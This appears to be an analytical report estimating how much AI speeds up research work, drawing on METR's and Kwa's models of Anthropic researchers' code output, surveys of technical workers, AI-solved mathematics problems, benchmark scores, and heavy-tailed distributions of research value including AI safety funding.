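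An example that METR gives elsewhere shows how wide the range can be. An academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no help with the other 36 hours. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 3.9. The website is presumably worth at least four hours of the academic's other work, or they wouldn't have built it, but less than 120 hours, or they would have built it by hand. The uplift in value could therefore be anything from 1 to 3.9, and measuring time more precisely won't narrow that range.

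In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic had not chosen to have an engineer work on it for that long, which suggests that the fixes were worth less than four years of an engineer's time, although a company short of engineers will also leave some worthwhile work undone.

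People can also switch tasks within a broad category, which the data don't show. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot could raise total productivity by about 17%. They found that conversations with Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%, and applied this saving to whole categories of work that make up 11% of all work, weighted by wages. METR thinks the result is probably too high. Someone who asks Claude for a memo based on given source material may finish it five times as fast, but save no time on the other memos and reports in the same category.

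### Kwa's estimate from code output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much Anthropic's researchers had gained from the eightfold rise in code. The simplest version of the model is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of research time spent on coding before AI. If code rises eightfold and other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and gets 8^0.5 = 2.83. AI would then be as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. METR's square-root formula for documents and code changes is the same function.

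The uplift depends on β, falling from 2.3 at β = 0.4 to exactly 2 at β = 1/3. Kwa holds β fixed for simplicity and says that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

Cobb-Douglas also assumes a particular answer to how well code can replace other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general function with an adjustable elasticity of substitution, written s here. When s is close to 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. When s is large, they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case s = 1. If AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, the uplift U and the rise in code output M are

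U = [βg^(s−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(s−1))

M = g^s / U^(s−1)

Anthropic has published M but not g. For each value of s, we can find the g that gives M = 8 and then calculate U.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Speed-up per hour of coding (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
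| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers with faster tools soon have all the code they can use and spend less time coding. To produce eight times the code in fewer hours, AI must have sped up coding by far more than eight times. The large amount of time this frees for other work makes up for the low value of the extra code. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend more time coding, which accounts for part of the eightfold rise. AI's speed-up must then be smaller, but each extra line is worth more.

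This near-cancellation is partly luck, because the effect of s disappears, to a first approximation, when M is e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same equations would give an uplift of 5.5 with s = 1 and 3.5 with s = 0.5. As Anthropic's code output grows, the estimate will depend more and more on the elasticity s, which nobody has measured.

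The model can also rule out very low values of s. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, even infinitely fast coding would only free the half of their time that researchers used to spend coding. They could then double their other work and use twice as much code, but never eight times as much. Kwa concludes that code must be a better substitute for other work than that. A sceptic could instead conclude that researchers are writing a lot of code they can't use.

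### Low-stakes code

The model so far treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up writing low-stakes code, such as a quick script, more than writing code for an important training run. Kwa's second model separates the two. It assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other.

Suppose that before AI, researchers split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. For them to produce eight times as much code in total, AI must make low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then move time to high-stakes code, which now limits their progress, and produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The combined output is worth about 6.2 times as much as before, and the uplift is the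 square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI. The uplift falls from 2.66 at 30% to 2.33 at 90%.

### How the uplift could be below two

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who could be compared added more code per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 1.22 to 2.57 times as much). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central figure, which would reduce the rise from eightfold to 4.4-fold. The model with two kinds of code then gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

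Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. However, researchers who produce code too fast to read it may stop noticing when it is bloated.

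Much of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa lists examples from METR, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. If people spend their time sensibly, even this code must have some value, but it can be low. When AI makes a task 25 times as fast, an hour with AI replaces 25 hours of work by hand, so the task is worth doing even if each of those 25 hours would have produced only a twenty-fifth of the usual value.

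But people may not spend their time sensibly. Coding with an agent can be more fun than other work, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did. This is a serious problem for Kwa's method, which infers the value of the extra code from researchers' choice to write it.

Kwa's colleague Nate Rush agrees that an uplift of two is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single number. Rush calculates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than 8. The simple model would then give an uplift of about 1.6.

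There is also reason to expect a higher figure, because Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If it also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After weighing all this, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5. That is reasonable if half of research time went on coding and most of the extra code is useful, but outsiders can't check either condition.

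### Why overall progress speeds up less

Anthropic's own estimate sounds much lower. In the document it published with its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company said that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. The two estimates can both be right, because progress depends on computing power as well as on people, and faster researchers don't get more chips to run experiments on.

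Kwa converts labour uplift into an overall speed-up in progress with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The formula multiplies labour uplift to the power 0.55 by the increase in computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, a labour uplift of 2.83 makes progress 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5.

Other conversions give smaller increases in the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling that pace would take a labour speed-up of about five times, and estimates that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model implies about eight times. Anthropic suggested that it would take roughly 40 times, or around ten times the uplift it had observed, which Redwood Research finds hard to believe. If each of these relationships has the same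 form as Greenblatt's, Kwa's 2.83 would speed up progress by 1.6, 1.4 or 1.2 times, respectively.

Anthropic has since raised its estimate. In a public document in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

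METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is consistent with Kwa's figure but is a weak test of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively guessed, Greenblatt's formula converts that range to a researcher uplift of about 1.5 to more than 5.

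### What technical workers report

A more direct approach is to ask people about value. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked them how much longer their recent tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked about value in three different ways, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

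The median speed uplift was 3 times, and the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The theory predicts this order if people have moved towards tasks that AI makes quick. METR had expected a larger gap, because a single website can easily inflate the speed figure. On one of the value questions, the median estimate was 1.3 times for a year before the survey and 2 times for the time of the survey, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

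These numbers are respondents' beliefs, and METR gives reasons to distrust them. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. The answers to two of the value questions should have been nearly the same but weren't. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

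METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a value uplift of at least ten times on two or more questions. It could see public results for two and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two others made claims that didn't match what METR believed agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as greater speed or quantity than as greater value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

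If gains in value are heavy-tailed, people like these seven would account for much of the total, and the median would not reflect their gains. METR's check found no convincing tenfold gain, which is some evidence against a very heavy tail. But seven cases is a small sample, and a result that will matter a great deal may not be visible after a month or two.

In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent gave a higher figure, estimating that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording describes old tasks, so by METR's ranking the uplift in value should be at least four. METR suspects that people answering such questions think of their new tasks instead, in which case four would be an upper limit. Favaro and Clark also expect that the true figure was somewhat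 lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

### When a few tasks hold most of the value

None of these models assumes that the value of research tasks follows a power law or any other heavy-tailed distribution. Kwa's model adds up lines of code, treating them as either all alike or of two kinds. If a few tasks are worth far more than the rest, the result depends on whether AI helps with those few.

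Suppose that all of a team's tasks take the same time and that the total value is the sum of the tasks' values. Suppose also that AI lets the team do eight times as many tasks of one kind without taking time from the others. The table shows the resulting uplift in value, using the top shares from the start of this report.

| Distribution of value across tasks | AI helps with the least valuable 90% | AI helps with the most valuable 10% |
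|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The number of tasks completed rises 7.3 times in the middle column and 1.7 times in the last column for every distribution. In the two most concentrated cases, the team in the last column completes far fewer tasks than the team in the middle column but produces more than twice as much value. The choice between a lognormal and a power law makes little difference here.

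The middle column is probably too generous. It assumes that the extra tasks are worth as much on average as earlier ones of the same kind, whereas people tend to do their most promising tasks first. How much this matters depends on how well they can tell which tasks are promising. Imagine a team with a large stock of ideas whose values are lognormal with σ = 2. Without AI it has time to try 10% of them, and with AI it can try 80%. In both cases it starts with the ideas it rates highest. The method used earlier for choosing researchers gives the uplift in value:

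| Correlation between forecast and actual value (on a log scale) | Uplift in value from trying eight times as many ideas |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1.3 |

Faster execution is worth most in fields where nobody can spot the good ideas in advance. A team that can't predict which ideas are good gets eight times the value from eight times the attempts, whereas a team with perfect judgement has already picked the best tenth of its ideas. That tenth holds 76% of the total value, so trying all the others could add at most 31%.

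If the same team could still try only 10% of its ideas, but AI advice improved its judgement enough to raise the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7, its output would be worth about 40% more. A count of merged code would miss this gain, because the team would write the same amount of code.

### Whether AI helps with the most valuable tasks

Anthropic said in April that AI contributed mostly to engineering and had less effect on research judgement. Favaro and Clark say people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That work could account for much more or less than 26% of the value.

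Favaro and Clark also describe a test of judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had chosen a poor next step, and had several models propose their own. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But this sample included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were rated better only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that models are improving but only weak evidence that they match researchers on the decisions that matter most.

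There is little outside evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and rarely test how well AI comes up with research ideas or ranks them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the research group tried six models on tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees.

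Favaro and Clark reply that judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress in AI comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If they are right, either value is spread over many modest improvements or AI can already do some of the most valuable tasks.

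One of their cases supports the second possibility. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the cause to one obscure setting in about two hours, when an engineer would normally need two or three days. The time saved is far less than the four years attributed to the 800 fixes, but it could have been worth more because so much other work was held up until the cause was found.

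Nobody has published data on how the value of research tasks is distributed inside an AI company, so the size of this effect is unknown. A company could first ask managers to name the year's most valuable results, without telling them how much AI had contributed to each. It could then trace whether AI had sped up those results, suggested them or played no part, and do the same for a random sample of ordinary tasks. METR recommends asking managers about gains in value, since managers may judge these gains more accurately than the people who do the work. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies also record how researchers divide their time. At Anthropic, the share of time still spent on coding would show which row of Kwa's table is closest to the truth.

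## AI discoveries in mathematics and average benchmark scores

Outsiders can rarely tell which results matter most inside an AI company. Mathematics is easier to judge because the results are public, and mathematicians knew which open problems were important long before AI could solve them. In November and early December 2026, AI systems solved four well-known ones:

- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.
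- The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. An internal OpenAI model disproved it, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).
- A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. OpenAI released one in November, a result that Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.
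- The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it with an Anthropic model.

AI has also produced hundreds of less famous results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Other results answer questions left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems that vary widely in difficulty. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026)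 ran a Google model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The model found apparently new solutions to five and existing solutions to eight more. The researchers concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than hard.

Nobody has a unit for the value of a theorem, so we can't test whether that value follows a power law. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) judge that at least three of the 372 October results are good enough to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. If the results' values were lognormal with σ = 2, the four most valuable would account for about 37% of the total value. That σ is a guess, and the results are too recent to check it using citations.

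### Successes per problem attempted

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that companies announce successes but usually not failures, so readers don't know how many problems were attempted. In August, for example, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500.

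TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI did give a total number of problems for the October release, about 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026, favouring interesting and difficult ones. With a budget of $300 per problem, five AI systems then tried to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

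| Test | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Erdős problems, new solutions only | 700 | 5 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about 500 (rumour) | 10 | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The great majority of attempts on open problems failed, even in the most successful release. These rates do not measure progress over time, because the problems and budgets differed.

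The rates also provide little information about the largest results. The October release included a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. This was the most important step towards the hypothesis before its full proof. OpenAI said the result did not come from its standard procedure. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, for the hypothesis itself, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Nobody outside these projects knows how many comparable efforts failed.

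Failed attempts also add to the cost of each success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. Each full solution took about 17 attempts, so it cost $1,700 to $17,000 if failed attempts cost the same as successful ones. Failed attempts may well have run for longer, so the true cost could be higher. On FrontierMath Erdős, the full budget for 68 problems comes to $20,400, or about $10,000 per solution. Even these costs are low compared with a mathematician's salary for a year spent on one problem.

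### Why one success can pay for many failures

A low success rate is tolerable when someone can cheaply pick out the successes. An attempt is worth making if

p × value of a success > cost of trying + cost of checking + expected harm from undetected errors

where p is the chance of success. Lean makes the last two terms small. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted, but that part can be short. The statement of October's result on the zeta function takes nine lines.

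Failures do more harm without this kind of check. In an early 2026 test, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, as The Sociable reports. In *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Feng and colleagues had experts grade 200 of Gemini's candidate solutions, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the October results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

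A single success is also enough to refute many conjectures, because they make a claim about every object of some kind. A search for a counterexample can therefore discard any number of failed candidates. The original Hirsch conjecture proposed a limit on how many edges are needed to travel between any two corners of a polyhedron, and in 2010 Francisco Santos refuted it by constructing one polyhedron that exceeded the limit by 5%. One unusual sphere refuted the smooth Poincaré conjecture. Of the 372 October results, 78 are counterexamples.

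If each try at a problem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. With p = 2%, 35 tries give about an even chance, and 100 tries give 87%.

In practice, tries at the same problem are seldom independent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an older example in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard problems in each of two runs. If it had a 12.5% chance on every problem each time, the two runs together would have solved about 11 different problems. They solved eight, because four were the same in both runs. The model could solve some of the problems but not most of them, so repetition helped less than the formula predicts from the average rate. In an extreme case, half of all problems have p = 4% and the rest are impossible. The average is 2%, but 100 tries at every problem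 would solve 49% of them, compared with 87% if every problem had p = 2%.

### How the best result grows

Across many problems, the value of the best result depends on both the number of attempts and how value is distributed. If value follows a power law with tail exponent α, the largest of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/α), so ten times as many draws typically multiply the best result by 10^(1/α), or about 4.6 when α = 1.5.

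The table shows how much the typical best result grows under other distributions. The typical best result of n draws is taken to be the value that one draw in n exceeds. The bell curve has a standard deviation equal to 15% of its mean.

| Distribution | From 10 to 100 draws | From 100 to 1,000 | From 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 1.13 times | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
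| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

If the value of results follows something like a bell curve, searching more problems barely improves the best result. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the number of problems multiplies the best result by the same factor, while under a lognormal that factor gradually shrinks. A few hundred problems are too few to distinguish these two reliably, so they are a poor basis for predicting the best result from a million.

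Even at α = 1.5, the value of the best result grows more slowly than the cost of the search, since ten times as many tries cost about ten times as much. A large search makes more sense if the smaller results are valuable too. Their expected total value grows in proportion to the number of tries, provided that the problems are equally promising.

First Proof (2026), a non-profit that tests AI on research problems mathematicians have already solved, measured how much extra computing improves results. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls the same model many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888. The two additional solutions therefore cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 each for the first seven. That price could be worth paying for an important theorem but not for a routine lemma.

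### When every job has to be good

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean, and a client who orders a floor plan usually can't accept 20 bad ones to get one brilliant one. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on this kind of work, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether the agent's work was at least as good as the original freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

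Whether a 41.3% success rate is impressive or inadequate depends on what the client needs. If projects succeed independently, the chance that at least one of five is good enough is 93%, and the chance that all five are is 1.2%. A client who can spot bad work at a glance could try the agent first and hire people for the remaining 59% of projects, but one who can't would use substandard work more often than not.

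The index also gives small and large jobs equal weight. The average project had cost about $630 and the median $200. The best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned a little over 1% of the money, because it tended to succeed on cheaper jobs. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is great progress, but the share of the money could have risen by more or less than the share of projects.

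Epoch AI tests models on the organisation's own work. The first round, in October, covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

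A model could average 82% without producing any fully acceptable work, because graders gave partial credit. Suppose a report must meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently 82% of the time. It would meet all ten in only 14% of reports. Someone has to find and fix the faults in the rest, which may take longer than you would expect from the score if the faults are hard to see.

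One remedy is to produce several drafts and keep the best, which requires a good judge. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work and tended to rely on first attempts in research tasks. If the value of drafts follows a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, a perfect judge choosing from ten would typically get one worth 4.7 times the median. If the judge's ratings correlated at 0.2 with the drafts' true values on a log scale, the chosen draft would typically be worth only 1.4 times the median. Extra drafts are therefore much less useful for a research article than for a theorem whose proof Lean can check.

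### What an average score hides

GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics show how misleading a single score can be. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Latent Space, and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. Experts find the problems in both tests difficult, but the FrontierMath problems have known answers, whereas nobody had solved the Erdős problems. The 97.6% is good evidence that the model can do most difficult calculations of a familiar kind, but it doesn't measure how often the model can find something new. The 3% isn't a general measure of this either, because a model that solved two deep problems would get the same score as one that solved two minor ones.

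Errors in a test can also distort the average. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems in a June 2026 update. If an answer key is wrong, a model can lose marks for a correct answer, so small differences between high scores on the earlier version may have had little to do with ability.

A score that combines several subjects can hide opposite strengths. On Epoch's overall index, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee breaks these scores down by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A mathematician could therefore have good reason to prefer Astra, and a software company to prefer Fable 5.1.

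Equal gains in success rate can also differ greatly in value. If the chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts rises from 0% to 1%, the chance of at least one success rises from 0% to 63%, which could be enough to solve an open problem. If the success rate instead rises from 99% to 100%, the chance that all 100 attempts succeed rises from 37% to 100%, which could let a company stop checking the work. An increase from 50% to 51% makes almost no difference to either chance. For a steady stream of separate jobs that a client can check easily, though, each extra point is worth about the same, so the average is the right measure.

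Some evaluators choose tasks by economic value. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that AI's impact is concentrated in a few fields, so a test that represents the whole economy includes many tasks where nobody would pay for the best models. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and finance, and excludes government and real estate. Its average score may therefore better reflect performance on valuable work, but this depends on their forecast of which fields will matter. An average within those fields can also hide whether a model succeeds on the few most valuable tasks.

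### Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

A search works best when its attempts differ. If AI leads scientists towards the same topics, they could publish many more papers without a matching increase in independent chances for a breakthrough.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026) used a language model to identify papers that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. But AI research covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI work cited each other 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists to established fields with plenty of data.

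The individual gains are weak evidence that AI made scientists more productive, because the most ambitious or best-funded scientists may have adopted it sooner. The gains are also averages of heavy-tailed quantities. The narrowing of topics is small next to the threefold difference in output, so it doesn't establish that AI reduces the number of breakthroughs. The data mostly concern earlier machine-learning methods, such as programs that classify images or predict structures, and may not apply to today's language models.

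Suppose that the value of ideas is lognormal with σ = 1, and that AI raises the median by 20% but narrows the distribution, reducing σ to 0.8. The mean would stay almost the same, but the best of 1,000 ideas would typically be worth about 35% less. A team would need about 7,000 of the new ideas to match the best of the original 1,000. It would therefore still typically find a better top idea if AI let it produce and test 10,000 ideas on the budget that previously covered 1,000.

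Experiments with earlier models have found different effects on the best ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers of short stories see ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated those stories higher on average, mainly because the less creative writers improved, while the most creative gained little. The stories written with AI were also more similar to each other.

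Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Ideas are Dimes a Dozen*. They compared 200 of GPT-4's ideas for products aimed at students with 200 from university students, and asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each one. GPT-4's ideas scored higher on average and made up 35 of the 40 highest-rated. However, the best-rated product in a survey may not be the best seller, and cheap consumer products have less room for rare breakthroughs than scientific research.

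In research, repetition can waste much of AI's advantage in quantity. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing. All but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates. With α = 1.5, the best of 4,000 independent ideas would typically be worth about seven times as much as the best of 200, so counting ideas without removing duplicates greatly overstates how thorough the search was.

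The recent mathematical results are much better evidence of what AI can achieve at its best. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, describes major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics. But some results draw heavily on existing human ideas. One of the two disproofs of the smooth Poincaré conjecture uses mathematical objects called lasagna modules, which Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, recalls defining with two colleagues. The October paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. AI may therefore be making more use of existing ideas without adding new ones as quickly, although combining old methods has always been a large part of mathematics.

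AI proofs may also contribute fewer new ideas than human proofs would. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages and was unusable. Mathematicians value a proof partly for methods they can apply elsewhere, and so far they know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding why.

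For ideas that no program can check, early ratings are a poor substitute for results. In the 2024 study, experts rated the AI ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 experts each spend over 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When reviewers saw the finished work, scores fell much further for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI ideas' lead. The experiment was too small to compare the very best ideas from each group, since a hit that occurs once in 100 ideas would probably not have appeared in either.

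## Choosing among AI safety research projects

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. No program like Lean can check whether a project has succeeded, and because the worst harms haven't happened, a funder may not know even years later which projects made them less likely. Many funders nevertheless assume that a few projects will matter far more than the rest. EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to support small, early-stage projects. It told donors to expect "power-law-distributed payoffs", with an occasional large success making up for many grants that achieve little, but cited no data on payoffs in the announcement.

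### The argument for rare successes

*Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), a series of essays by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, argues that a small share of safety research produces most of its value. Their data come from machine learning as a whole. Among 5,155 papers published at 12 leading conferences in 2016, the top 1% received 52.7% of the citations, and one paper, on Adam, a method for training neural networks, received 11.6%.

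These figures don't establish whether the distribution is a power law. If the top 1% of papers receive 52.7% of citations, the top 0.1% would receive about 38% under a power law and about 24% under a lognormal. The actual share was 30.4%, roughly halfway between.

Citations are also very unequal in research on bias in AI, a neighbouring field. *Whose fairness?* (2026) reports a median of 9 citations and a mean of 93.5 across 692 papers. If those citations are lognormally distributed, σ is about 2.2 and the top 1% of papers receive about 44% of the citations. But citations measure influence on other researchers, and nobody has shown that reductions in AI risk are distributed the same way.

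Hendrycks and Woodside also explain why impact should be concentrated. Like Shockley, they think the factors behind a researcher's success multiply together. These factors include time, drive, good taste in problems, collaborators and computing power. They therefore advise funders to select on several factors at once. For example, a team of only mathematics-olympiad medallists may be less valuable than one with more varied skills.

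They also advise starting early, since later research builds on earlier research and early success attracts money and collaborators. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. But they acknowledge that new methods in machine learning regularly make old ones obsolete. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for people and data than for techniques. Someone working on AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that was still useful in 2022, but could have trained researchers or built a lasting data set.

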